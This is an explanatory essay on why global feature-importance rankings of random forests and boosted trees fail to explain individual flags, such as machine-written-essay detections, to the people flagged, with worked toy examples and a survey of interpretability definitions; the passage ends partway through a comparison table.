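# Why feature-importance summaries of tree ensembles may fail to explain decisions to non-technical people

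## How a tree ensemble flags a case and how its features are ranked

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, which are small flowcharts of yes/no tests, into a single score. The two common kinds are random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Both are often used as detectors, which score cases for suspected wrongdoing or risk and flag every case whose score reaches a threshold. A case could be a card payment that may be fraudulent or an essay that a chatbot may have written. The model's inputs, called features, are measured properties of the case, such as the amount of a payment or the average length of a sentence. Developers usually publish such a model with a ranking of its features by how much the model relies on them. The ranking describes the model's behaviour over thousands of cases, but a student whose essay was flagged wants to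 know why the model flagged that essay.

Tabular foundation models, a newer alternative to tree ensembles, are large neural networks trained in advance on many tables so that they can make predictions on an unfamiliar one. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared them with boosted trees and ordinary neural networks on 3,030 datasets, with every model at standard settings, and found no general winner. For fraud, speed is a good reason to stay with trees. According to *Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026), a fraud scorer has to answer in under 2 milliseconds, and the best foundation models take between 151 and 1,275 milliseconds on a graphics processor. CatBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, took 1.2 milliseconds on one core of an ordinary processor. It was somewhat less accurate, with an average AUC (roughly, the chance that a model scores a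 random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.876 over 153 datasets, against 0.908 for the strongest foundation model.

Tree ensembles are also used to detect machine-written text. Aityan, Claster and colleagues (2025), in *A Lightweight Approach to Detection of AI-Generated Texts Using Stylometric Features*, took 20,000 essays from a public collection, half of them machine-written, and reduced each to 68 numbers measuring features such as sentence length, reading ease, variety of vocabulary and spelling errors. They trained a random forest of 100 trees on most of the essays, and it classified the rest with about 95 percent accuracy. It wrongly labelled 51 of the 1,013 human essays in the test as machine-written. Ochab, Matias and colleagues (2025), in *StylOch at PAN*, used boosted trees with several thousand features for the same task and described their approach as explainable.

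### One tree

A case starts at the top of a decision tree. Each test sends it left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. To build the tree, a program searches the available features for the test that best separates the classes in the training data, splits the data with that test, and repeats the search within each group until a stopping rule is met.

People can read the result. Breiman (2001), the statistician who introduced random forests, tells a story about this in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. In the late 1970s he studied delays in criminal trials, grew a large tree from Colorado's court records, and took the state's assembled judges through it on an overhead projector. One of the splits set apart District N, where cases took longer. He passed over it without comment, but on his way out he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District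 N were dragging their feet." It is only an anecdote, and nobody tested what the judges had understood. Still, people with no training in the method had found a line in the model and drawn a conclusion from it. (Whether the conclusion was fair is another matter. The split recorded that cases in District N took longer and gave no reason why.)

A single tree also explains the individual case, because the tests along the case's path are the whole reason it ended in its leaf. Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, give a tree that predicts household income from answers to an American social survey. It has four leaves, so four sentences of the form "if this and this, then that income" describe it completely. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, point out that a person can work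 out a small tree's prediction by hand, without mathematics, but that a tree loses this property as it grows.

### Hundreds of trees

Single trees predict rather badly. In tests that Breiman reported, a single tree misclassified 12.4 percent of a set of printed letters, while a forest misclassified 3.4 percent. The gain was smaller on a set of diabetes records, where the error fell only from 25.3 to 24.2 percent.

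*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) adds randomness in two places. The program draws a separate training set for each tree from the original data with replacement, so some cases appear several times and about a third do not appear. At each split, it can choose only from a small random group of features. A new case goes down every tree, each tree votes for one class, and the forest predicts the class with the most votes. A detector can use the share of votes for "machine-written" or "fraud" as its score.

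The randomness matters because identical trees would all make the same mistakes. Breiman proved that a forest's error is at most ρ(1 − s²)/s², where s is the strength of the individual trees and ρ is the correlation between their outputs. He conceded that the bound is probably loose, but it shows that a forest needs good trees that make different mistakes.

Boosting fits small trees one after another, each to the gap between the right answers and the combined predictions of the trees before it. Suppose, simplifying a little, that the right score for a machine-written essay is 1 and the first tree gives it 0.6. The second tree learns to predict the remaining 0.4. If it adds 0.3, the third tree has 0.1 left to correct. The final score is the sum of several hundred such corrections. Boosting became a standard choice in the 2010s. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016), the paper describing one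 of the best-known boosting programs, reports that every top-ten team in a large 2015 data-mining contest used the program.

Liu and his co-authors also fitted a boosted ensemble of 500 six-level trees to the income survey. Each tree has up to 64 leaves, so the ensemble can contain up to 32,000 rules, compared with four in the single tree. It accounted for 55 percent of the variation in income among people outside its training data, against 28 percent for the single tree. Few developers would give up that much accuracy just to make the model easier to read.

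Ensembles are hard to follow partly because they contain so many rules, but also because every case follows hundreds of paths at once and no single path decides the outcome. Someone who traced a case through one tree in a 500-tree ensemble would know only one of the 500 votes. Breiman graded single trees A+ for interpretability and forests F, and called tracing a vote of 100 trees "a Herculean task". Barredo Arrieta and colleagues likewise concluded in 2019 that combining trees removes every property that makes a single tree transparent.

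These were judgements by experienced people, and a mathematical argument for them came later. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) asked how much computing it takes to answer certain questions about one decision, such as whether particular features of the case would have settled the outcome whatever values the others took, and what is the smallest set of features whose change could reverse it. For a single tree, a program can answer either question in a time that grows modestly with the size of the tree. For an ensemble, nobody knows an efficient general method for answering either, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Making the individual trees very small does not help, but having few of them does, so a few deep trees are easier to explain than many shallow ones.

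The result concerns how much computation is needed in the worst case, so it proves nothing directly about what people can follow. A program may still find the answers for many forests. But the result does show that the problem comes from combining the trees rather than from the individual trees, which matches what anyone can see by printing out a few of them.

### Describing what nobody can read through

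If people cannot read a whole ensemble, they need someone to explain it to them. A global explanation describes how a model behaves over all cases, while a local explanation describes why it gave its output for one case. A diagram of a small tree provides both, since it shows the overall logic and the path of any one case, but an ensemble needs separate global and local explanations.

In *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation*, Sondag, Meinecke and colleagues (2025) list what users of a random forest should be able to do, with separate entries for understanding the overall decision process and understanding how a particular decision comes about. To help draw up the list, they interviewed two researchers, one in computational modelling and one in geography, who use forests in their work but are not machine-learning experts. Both mainly wanted to know whether the model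 worked well enough to use and which features mattered. Two people is a very small sample, but their wishes make sense for someone deciding whether to trust a tool, which is a different position from that of a person the tool has flagged.

A ranking of features is a global explanation. It is usually based on feature importance, a score for how much the model relies on one feature. *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (2015) describes two such scores for forests: mean decrease in impurity (impurity importance) and mean decrease in accuracy (better known as permutation importance).

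### Impurity importance

Impurity measures how mixed a group's labels are. The most common version, Gini impurity, is the chance that two random draws from the group (putting the first back before taking the second) carry different labels. For two classes with shares p and q, it equals 1 − p² − q², which ranges from 0 when the group has only one class to 0.50 when the classes are evenly mixed.

A tree starts with 100 texts, half of them machine-written, so their impurity is 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.50. It splits them by whether their sentences are of even length. One group has 40 texts by machines and 10 by people, and the other has 10 by machines and 40 by people. Each group has an impurity of 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32, so the average after the split is also 0.32. The split lowers impurity by 0.18, and this reduction counts toward the importance of the feature "even sentence length".

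A feature usually appears in many splits, some near the top of a tree and some far down, where few cases arrive. The score therefore weights each fall in impurity by the share of training cases that reach the split. If only a quarter of the texts had reached the split just described, it would have earned 0.045 instead of 0.18. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) gives the full recipe, which adds up these weighted falls over every split that uses the feature and averages the sums over all the trees:

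$$\text{Importance}(X_j)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\;\sum_{t \text{ in tree } m \text{ that splits on } X_j} p(t)\,\Delta i(t)$$

Here M is the number of trees, p(t) is the share of cases that reach split t, and Δi(t) is the decrease in impurity at that split. When Gini impurity is used, the result is also called Gini importance.

The score takes little extra computation, because the program already calculates the falls in impurity as it grows the trees. But it doesn't show which class a feature points towards. The score would still be 0.18 if the group with even sentences had held 10 machine texts and 40 human ones, so that even sentences pointed towards a human author. The score also has a clear meaning only under conditions that real data seldom meet. Scornet (2020) proved in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression* that it divides the variation in the output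 cleanly among the features when they are independent and do not interact.

### Permutation importance

The other score ignores the inside of the trees and works by sabotage. If a model relies on a feature, then scrambling that feature should make its predictions worse. The version in Breiman's *Random Forests* goes like this:

1. After growing a tree, take the training cases that the random draw left out of its training set. The tree has never seen them, so they make a fair test.
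2. Shuffle the values of one feature among those cases. The feature keeps its overall spread of values, but each case now carries a value that belongs to some other case.
3. Run the altered cases down the tree and record its votes.
4. When all the trees are done, count how often the majority vote is wrong, and compare that with the error before shuffling. The percentage rise is the feature's importance.

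Later versions compute the rise in error for each tree separately and average over the trees.

In one of Breiman's examples, a forest predicted whether each of 435 members of the US Congress was a Republican or a Democrat from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling one of the votes tripled the error. He then built a forest on that vote alone, and it was wrong for 4.3 percent of members, about the same as with all 16. The ranking was useful for identifying a vote that predicted party well across the whole dataset, but it did not show which party had voted yes.

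Researchers who also want to know which way a feature pushes the output need another tool. *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection* (2026) tests a random forest that detects machine-written text. It shuffles whole groups of stylistic features to measure how far performance drops. For direction, it uses signed scores based on Shapley values, which credit each feature with its part in a single output.

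### A detector small enough to print

Now for an invented detector of machine-written essays. It has three yes/no features: even sentence length (E), common vocabulary (V) and no spelling mistakes (S). Each is true of half of all texts, and they are independent, so knowing one says nothing about the others. Its three trees are as simple as trees can be:

- Tree 1 votes "machine" if E is true.
- Tree 2 votes "machine" if E and V are both true.
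- Tree 3 votes "machine" if S is true.

The score is the share of trees that vote "machine", and the detector flags a text at a score of 2/3 or more. Three yes/no features allow eight kinds of text, all equally common:

| E: even sentences | V: common vocabulary | S: no spelling mistakes | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Score | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | machine | machine | machine | 1 | **yes** |
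| yes | yes | no | machine | machine | human | 2/3 | **yes** |
| yes | no | yes | machine | human | machine | 2/3 | **yes** |
| yes | no | no | machine | human | human | 1/3 | no |
| no | yes | yes | human | human | machine | 1/3 | no |
| no | yes | no | human | human | human | 0 | no |
| no | no | yes | human | human | machine | 1/3 | no |
| no | no | no | human | human | human | 0 | no |

This detector flags three texts in eight, which makes it unusable in a school but keeps the arithmetic short. With only three trees, the table is complete. A real forest has no such table, so its developers would publish a chart of feature importances instead. The same chart is easy to calculate here.

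Permutation importance in its original form counts errors, which requires knowing who wrote each text. These texts are imaginary and have no authors, so we will measure importance by how far the score moves, up or down, when we shuffle a feature.

Shuffling E gives each text the E value of a randomly chosen text. Half the time, the new value equals the old one and the score stays the same. When the value changes, tree 1 always changes its vote, which moves the score by 1/3. If the text's vocabulary is common, tree 2 also changes its vote, and the score moves by 2/3 in total. Half of the texts have common vocabulary, so the score moves by an average of 1/2 for texts whose E value changed and 0.25 across all texts.

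S is simpler. It feeds only tree 3, so an altered text always moves by 1/3, and the average over all texts is half of that, 0.167. V feeds only tree 2, where it makes a difference only if E is true. An altered text therefore moves by 1/3 half the time and otherwise stays put, which gives 1/6 for altered texts and 0.083 over all texts. These are the three bars that a reader would see:

| Feature | Importance | |
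|---|---|---|
| Even sentence length | ████████████ | 0.25 |
| No spelling mistakes | ████████ | 0.167 |
| Common vocabulary | ████ | 0.083 |

The chart correctly shows that the detector relies most on sentence length and least on vocabulary, so a developer could use it to decide which measurement needs the most care. But each bar is an average over very different kinds of text. The short bar for vocabulary combines texts with uneven sentences, where vocabulary has no effect, and texts with even sentences, where it controls a third of the score.

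Ana and Ben have each handed in an essay they wrote themselves. Ana's has even sentences, common vocabulary and some spelling mistakes. Ben's has even sentences, unusual vocabulary and no spelling mistakes. These essays are the second and third rows of the big table. Trees 1 and 2 vote "machine" on Ana's essay, and trees 1 and 3 vote "machine" on Ben's. Both essays score 2/3, and the detector flags both.

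Ana and Ben both ask why the detector flagged their essays, and both receive the same bar chart, which the developers computed once, over all texts, before either essay existed. The second-longest bar stands for clean spelling, but Ana's spelling was not clean. The shortest bar stands for common vocabulary, which Ben's essay does not have. The chart may not help either of them understand why the detector flagged their own essay.

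## What "interpretable" and "explainable" mean, and why authors disagree

The developers who sent Ana and Ben the bar chart might add that their detector is interpretable, but researchers would disagree about that. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, listed gradient-boosted trees among the models that researchers had claimed were interpretable. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) called random forests black boxes, because their complex structure makes them hard to understand even for experts in the subject. Both kinds of model combine many trees, so most of the disagreement must be about what "interpretable" means.

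Researchers also don't reserve "explainable" for simple models. Ochab and colleagues, for example, applied the word to their boosted trees. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) had already complained that papers kept claiming interpretability without defining it, and asked anyone who made such a claim to define it first.

### Definitions that look at the model

Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which covers whatever else people can learn from a model after training it. He finds transparency at three levels:

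- A model is simulatable if a person could step through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time.
- It is decomposable if each part has a plain meaning of its own, as a split does when it reads "average sentence longer than 20 words".
- Its training is transparent if people understand what the training algorithm will do, for example because somebody has proved that it always arrives at one particular solution.

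Lipton argues that no family of models has these properties automatically. A very deep tree can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Lipton also points out that "reasonable time" could refer to reading the whole model or only to working out one case. Anyone can step through the invented three-tree detector in half a minute. If the same method used 500 trees, each putting an essay through ten tests, a person who needed one second per test would take about 83 minutes to work out one essay. That is tedious but possible, and the person would end up with 500 votes but no short explanation of why the essay was suspicious.

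Post-hoc explanations include written reasons, pictures and comparisons with similar cases. People also explain themselves this way. A teacher can give reasons for suspecting an essay, although nobody can inspect the teacher's brain. Lipton warns that such reasons can be plausible but false, as when a university credits an applicant's "leadership" for a decision based on race or gender. A feature ranking does not fit neatly into either of his categories, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Developers calculate it after training, but to find out how the model works. Lipton concedes that the boundary is not sharp, and he counts attempts to find out which parameters matter as a kind of transparency.

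Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines the terms differently. She calls a model interpretable if its designers constrained its form so that people can use it directly, or so that it respects something known about the subject (for instance, that a score should only rise as a certain feature rises). Explainable machine learning means building a second model to explain the first, which she opposes for high-stakes decisions because the second model can misdescribe the first. She also says that no single definition can fit every field, and that models range from fully transparent to lightly constrained.

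Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned this definition into an optimisation problem. The program looks for the model f that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Loss}(f,z_i)+C\cdot\text{InterpretabilityPenalty}(f)$$

while obeying any fixed limits on its form. The first term is the average error over the n training cases, and C sets how heavily the program penalises a model for being hard to read. Someone designing a single tree could count mistakes as the loss, set C at 0.01 per leaf and allow no more than ten leaves. The program would then add a leaf only if it removed more than one mistake per hundred cases. The ordinary recipe for a random forest has no penalty for being hard to read. The right penalty also depends on the data. Using few features usually makes a model of tabular data easier to understand, but a model that classified photographs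 from a handful of pixels would be no clearer for it.

Rudin objects partly to the word "explanation" itself, because it suggests an account of what the model calculated. She would rather call many so-called explanations "summary statistics" or "trends". The chart that Ana and Ben received fits that description well.

### Definitions that look at the reader

Doshi-Velez and Kim do not distinguish between "interpretable" and "explainable". They define interpretability as the ability to explain something to people or present it in a form they can understand. They criticized researchers for declaring a class of models interpretable without evidence, on the notion that "you'll know it when you see it", and then competing to build the best model in that class. They wanted experiments, preferably with the people who would use the system in their work, or otherwise with volunteers on simplified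 tasks. They considered a substitute measure, such as the number of leaves in a tree, most appropriate once experiments with people had validated that class of model. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explainable AI in decision making, still classifies evaluations by their scheme.

One of their simplified tasks is forward simulation, in which a person sees a case and an explanation and has to predict the model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, based their definition on this kind of task, and they also do not distinguish "interpretable" from "explainable". They call a model interpretable if it is simulatable, meaning that a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. Lipton uses the same term to mean that a person can follow the model's calculation, which is a different requirement because a person can sometimes predict an output without following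 the calculation.

For example, the eight rows of the three-tree detector reduce to one sentence: it flags a text if the sentences are even and the text also has common vocabulary, no spelling mistakes, or both. Someone could predict every flag correctly from that sentence alone, without knowing that the detector contained any trees. The bar chart alone would not be enough, because it does not show which combinations of features are enough for a flag.

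Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, also treats "interpretable" and "explainable" as equivalent. It uses Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. By this definition, a model can be quite interpretable to its developer but hardly interpretable to Ben.

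Miller also points out that showing someone a chain of causes is not the same as explaining, and that for most AI models it is unreasonable to expect a lay user to make sense of such a chain. A justification also differs from an explanation, because it argues that a decision was good without necessarily describing how the system reached it. Telling Ben that the detector is right about 95 percent of the time would be a justification, but he would learn nothing about his own essay.

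### Mechanism and meaning

In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Broniatowski (2021) distinguishes explanation from interpretation. An explanation describes the mechanism behind an output and mainly serves technical staff, who may want to repair or improve the system. An interpretation gives the output's meaning in context, so that the user can decide what to do. One of his examples is a car's "check engine" light. An explanation might be that the car's internal program detected irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs to go to a mechanic.

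He makes the same distinction for a rejected rental application. The explanation lists the coefficients in the model's equation and shows that the applicant's details give a result below the threshold. The interpretation is that the applicant has no rental history and should establish one.

This is nearly the reverse of everyday speech, in which the rejected applicant would ask for an explanation and not expect coefficients. Lawmakers also use the word in the everyday way. Broniatowski quotes an introductory passage of the European Union's data protection regulation that refers to a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". A landlord who applied Broniatowski's definition to that passage might send the applicant the equation. He still insists on the difference because, if the two words name different jobs for different audiences, designers and regulators can set a separate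 standard for each.

The car example suits a driver better than it suits an accused student. The driver needs to know what to do next and has no particular reason to dispute what the light indicates. Ana could get a clear interpretation, such as "your essay resembles machine-written ones, so a teacher will talk to you", and still have no way to check whether the detector measured her essay correctly.

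Five months later the same agency published a different usage in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), which Broniatowski co-authored. Its first principle counts any evidence or reasoning about an output or a process as an explanation, whether or not it is correct or anyone can follow it. Separate principles hold that an explanation should be meaningful to its intended audience and accurate about the system. The bar chart would satisfy the first principle, but Ana would care about the others, because they cover whether she can understand the chart and whether it is accurate.

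In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) apply four established accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science to neural networks used in medicine, and their argument carries over easily to forests. Under the oldest account, explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular facts. In Ana's case, the three trees and the threshold serve as the laws, her essay's features are the facts, and the flag follows from them. With 500 trees, the deduction is far too long to hold in mind, but it is still a deduction. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that complexity makes an explanation harder for people to understand but does not make the model less explainable.

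They admit that this view counts many bad accounts as explanations. They prefer to keep explanation separate from understanding, although critics would say that an account nobody understands explains nothing. They argue that understanding depends partly on the person, so if explanation required it, the same account would be an explanation for an engineer but not for a patient. They use "interpretation" to mean turning an explanation into a more understandable one. The one-sentence rule for the small detector is an exact interpretation, since it flags the same texts as the trees. For a large forest, the simpler version would usually be approximate or cover only some of the cases.

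Like Erasmus and colleagues, Broniatowski ties explanation to how an output came about, but they disagree about how to arrive at a plain account. Erasmus and colleagues rework the technical account into a plain one. Broniatowski relies on a psychological theory in which people form the gist of something alongside a detailed record of it, without deriving the gist from the detail. If he is right, repeatedly simplifying a forest's calculations may never produce the message that a student needs. He describes the data that directly support his distinction as preliminary, so the question remains open.

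### A working usage

From here on, "interpretable" describes a model whose parts and overall workings people can inspect. "Explainable" describes a model for which the person concerned can get, understand and check the reasons for an individual decision.

Having two words is useful because either property can occur without the other. A teacher can explain a judgement even though nobody can inspect the brain behind it, and a student flagged by a forest may get no reason even though every split can be inspected. The requirement that people can check the reasons comes from Lipton's point about contesting decisions. He argues that an explanation helps someone contest a decision only if it makes claims that could be false and there is some way to change the decision if they are.

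Other authors would object to this usage. Broniatowski nearly reverses the two meanings, and Miller sees no need for two terms. Rudin would probably find the first definition too broad, since a forest can meet it just because its owners can open the model file.

### One forest, many verdicts

A forest of 500 decision trees might detect machine-written essays from easily understood measurements such as sentence length. Its developers can inspect every tree, but they give students only a score and a ranking of features, without explaining the result for any individual essay.

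| Definition | What it asks | Does the forest pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton: simulatable | Can a person step through the model in a reasonable time? | No |
| Lipton: decomposable | Does each part have a plain meaning? | Yes, because the measurements are readable |
| Lipton: transparent training | Do people understand what training will do? | Partly: the recipe is simple, but each random run grows different trees |
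| Lipton: post-hoc explanation | Does an account given afterwards achieve a stated purpose? | Yes for finding influential features, no for explaining one flag |
| Rudin: interpretable | Did designers constrain its form so that people can use it directly? | No |
| Rudin: explainable | Has someone built a second model to account for it? | Not yet, but someone could |
| Broniatowski: interpretable | Does the user learn what the output means for a decision? | No |
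| Broniatowski: explainable | Can someone describe how it produced the output? | Yes, an engineer can print every test and vote |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Can someone present it to a human in understandable terms? | Unknown without a test on people |
| Hase and Bansal | Can people predict its output for new cases? | Unknown without a test on people |
| Miller | How well does an observer understand the cause of a decision? | Better for a developer than for a student |
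| Phillips and colleagues: explanation | Does any evidence or reasoning come with it? | Yes, the ranking is enough |
| Phillips and colleagues: meaningful | Does the intended audience understand that evidence? | Depends on the audience |
| Erasmus and colleagues: explainable | Does the output follow from rules and facts? | Yes, however long the deduction |
| Erasmus and colleagues: interpretable | Can someone turn that deduction into a more understandable account? | Probably, with some loss of accuracy |
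| Working usage: interpretable | Can people inspect its parts and overall workings? | Yes, with effort |
| Working usage: explainable | Can the person concerned understand and check the reasons for one decision? | No |

The same forest passes some of these tests and fails others, so whether it is interpretable depends on who needs to understand it and what question they have. Broniatowski insists that the audience matters, and Doshi-Velez and Kim explain much of why the question does. They suggest that people looking for scientific patterns or bias may need a global explanation, whereas someone who wants a decision justified needs a local one. The ranking is a global explanation, so it serves the first group but does not justify a decision to Ana.

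### Is the dispute only about words?

Some of the disagreement is only about words. Lipton's "post-hoc explanation" covers much of what Rudin calls "explanation", and a reader could swap those terms without losing much. But suppose a university will buy only an interpretable detector and has two offers. One supplier sells the 500-tree forest with a short, plainly worded note for each flagged essay. The other sells a list of six rules, one of which reads "type-token ratio below 0.43" (the number of different words divided by the total number of words).

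A purchasing officer who follows Rudin would buy the six rules, because the officer can read the whole model, while the forest's notes are a separate account that could be wrong. An officer who follows Broniatowski would consider what teachers and students will receive, and might well prefer the forest, because they can learn what a flag means from its notes but not from a type-token ratio. An officer who uses Hase and Bansal's definition would have to test how well people predict each detector's flags before choosing.

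The university could drop the word and write down what it wants, for example that a flagged student must be able to find out which measurements of the essay led to the flag and check them. That would end the argument about the word, but the university would still have to decide whether that requirement was right, and Rudin and Broniatowski would probably give it different advice.

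## First view: a global ranking of features is enough

The university's simplest option is to publish only the supplier's ranking of features. This is cheap, but its defenders have better arguments for it.

Supporters of this view hold that outsiders most need to know whether a detector works by acceptable means. If the ranking for an essay detector had the student's first language near the top, that would be reason enough to scrap the detector without looking at any essays. A ranking can also reveal accidental signals. Suppose all the machine-written essays in the training data were plain text files and all the human ones were Word documents, so the detector learned to recognise the file type. A flagged student would be unlikely to discover this from one case, but an auditor with a ranking could spot it quickly.

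A ranking is also a single document, so every student, teacher and journalist gets the same one, and anyone can compare this year's with last year's. Explanations of single cases can be produced faster than people can read them. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a company whose engineers checked a smile detector with heatmaps, which colour the parts of a picture that affected the model's output. The engineers could check one video this way, but not 100 million frames.

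A global ranking also gives less help to students who want to cheat. If a student learns which two phrases tipped an essay over the threshold, the next student who uses a chatbot can use that information too. At another company in the same survey, a quality team took single posts, found the words that mattered most to a classifier, and changed as few of them as possible until the classification flipped. The team was testing its own model, but a cheat could use the same method. A ranking reveals less because it isn't about any particular text, though anyone who reads that a detector counts stock phrases can still delete them. It is unclear how much safer the ranking is.

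Developers of detectors often write as though a ranking of features were enough to explain a detector's decisions. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) compares many kinds of text detector, including a boosted ensemble of 400 trees, each up to six levels deep, that used more than 60 features. On answers written by people and by ChatGPT, the ensemble had an AUC of 0.9996, about as good as the best neural networks in the comparison. The paper calls it "fully interpretable" and names its most useful features: how much the predictability of the text varies from sentence to sentence, and how often the text uses stock phrases, such as "it is worth noting", and connecting words.

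That list is useful because it suggests that the detector responds to style. Chatbots tend to write longer answers than people, so Baidya and colleagues also removed length as an accidental signal by matching the human and machine answers for length before training. But "fully" is an overstatement, because the ensemble can hold 25,600 rules and nobody can measure predictability by hand. The predictability scores come from GPT-2, an old language model that is itself a neural network.

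In *Statistical Crime Linkage*, the British researchers Judd, Tansell and colleagues (2025) looked for a model that could help police work out whether the same suspect had committed two romance frauds. Police guidelines from 2023 require AI tools to be explainable, so the researchers graded each method's explainability as limited, moderate or adequate. Random forests got "adequate", the top grade. The researchers conceded that many trees are harder to follow than one, but argued that a developer can average a forest into a "most-representative" tree, which people find intuitive. XGBoost got the same grade, partly on the mistaken grounds that it ends in a single tree. Boosting adds up the outputs of all its trees, and their own XGBoost model ran for 300 rounds.

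These grades are the researchers' own judgement, not the result of a test with police officers. They finally recommended a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two classes, instead of a forest, because the support vector machine missed the fewest links. Its ranking of 51 features put the amount of money stolen and whether the suspect was male at the top. In the test, the model flagged 205 of 366 pairs of cases, and 15 of the flagged pairs were real links. The ranking would not help a detective decide which of the 205 to look at first.

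### Authorship or quirks of the corpus?

The best evidence for rankings comes from Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026). In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, they asked whether text detectors learn how machines write or only the quirks of their training texts. They used two collections from detection contests held in 2025. PAN CLEF has 23,707 training texts (essays, news and fiction), and COLING has about 610,000 English ones from a wider range of sources, including Wikipedia and Reddit. They calculated 38 features for each text, such as the number of paragraphs and the share of pronouns, and kept the 30 that worked best for each collection.

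They then trained four models on each collection: a random forest, XGBoost, a support vector machine, and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of machine texts that the model flags.

| Model | PAN CLEF, tested on PAN CLEF | PAN CLEF, tested on COLING | COLING, tested on COLING | COLING, tested on PAN CLEF |
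|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97.34 | 76.59 | 76.79 | 78.05 |
| XGBoost | 96.94 | 67.23 | 78.53 | 78.56 |
| Random forest | 95.82 | 74.86 | 80.25 | 79.95 |
| Logistic regression | 95.48 | 76.53 | 75.50 | 82.84 |

XGBoost's score fell by almost 30 points when it was trained on PAN CLEF and tested on COLING. The scores of models trained on COLING held steady on PAN CLEF, but they were much lower to begin with. Results on text from newer chatbots were also uneven. The best PAN CLEF model missed 23 percent of the texts by GPT-5.2 but less than 1 percent of those by Gemini 3 Pro. The best COLING model missed 3 percent of the GPT-5.2 texts and 18 percent of the Gemini 3 Pro texts.

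To find out what the models had learned, Pudasaini and colleagues ranked features globally for each collection, mostly by averaging Shapley values over many texts. Part-of-speech diversity, a measure of how evenly a text mixes nouns, verbs and other word classes, dominated the PAN CLEF ranking. In the COLING ranking, the number of paragraphs came first, followed by how far a compression program could shrink the text. The rankings should have been similar if the models had learned general traits of machine writing, so the researchers concluded that the models had learned traits of the particular collections instead.

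They followed up the paragraph count by examining the COLING forest's results on 10,000 test texts. The median was one paragraph for both the machine texts it correctly flagged and the human texts it wrongly flagged, but 17 for the human texts it correctly cleared. To a large extent, then, the forest was detecting line breaks. It flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts, or 74 percent, a figure that the paper makes little of. Its F1 was about 80, but a detector that flagged every text would have scored 77 on this sample.

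Rankings are meant for cases like this. The forest's F1 score looked respectable and nobody could have read its trees, but an auditor who saw "number of paragraphs" at the top of the list would know what to investigate.

The models probably learned more than quirks, though. Pudasaini and colleagues also tested them on a third collection, Ghostbuster, which was not used in training. The best single PAN CLEF model averaged an F1 of 64 there, but all four PAN CLEF models combined averaged 94.6, which would be unlikely if they had learned only the peculiarities of PAN CLEF.

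Part-of-speech diversity, the top feature in the PAN CLEF ranking, also has odd values. The study defines it as an entropy, and for human texts it averages 2.3 in PAN CLEF and 12.0 in COLING. An entropy of 12 bits would require at least 4,096 word classes, but programs that label English words use only a few dozen, so the two collections' numbers seem to come from different formulas. If the models used those numbers, the ones trained on PAN CLEF received meaningless values for their most important feature when they were tested on COLING, and part of the drop in F1 is a measurement error. This is a point in favour of rankings, because they show which feature to check first.

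Even so, the researchers don't think a ranking is enough for a student. They want institutions to require an explanation of each decision and to forbid punishment based on a detector's score alone.

### Mostly engineers

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations in 2019 and found that organisations mostly used explanations internally. Machine-learning engineers were the most common users and wanted to check and debug their models. Some loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators also received explanations. The most popular kind of explanation was a set of scores for a single case, which the interviewees called feature importance. Organisations did not show these scores to the people affected by the decisions.

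Nobody in the survey reported using global explanations outside research, although the survey concentrated on local ones. One organisation planned to give risk analysts average Shapley values, which could show, for example, that age had mattered most on average among people refused a loan. This is a sensible use of a global summary, because whether age should count is a question about the whole model.

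The interviews are seven years old, and practice may well have changed, but the two forest users Sondag and colleagues interviewed in 2025 still wanted much the same things as the engineers did.

The survey also weakens one argument for rankings. The company with the smile detector had another model for detecting raised cheeks, and heatmaps showed that it relied on the mouth, because people who smile usually raise their cheeks too. So explanations of single cases can also expose accidental signals, at least when an engineer looks at enough of them.

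### A twin with the same bars

The small essay detector could have a twin that differs only in tree 3. The original's tree 3 votes "machine" if the essay has no spelling mistakes, while the twin's votes "machine" if it has some.

| Even sentences | Common vocabulary | No spelling mistakes | Original | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 1, **flag** | 2/3, **flag** |
| yes | yes | no (Ana) | 2/3, **flag** | 1, **flag** |
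| yes | no | yes (Ben) | 2/3, **flag** | 1/3 |
| yes | no | no | 1/3 | 2/3, **flag** |
| no | yes | yes | 1/3 | 0 |
| no | yes | no | 0 | 1/3 |
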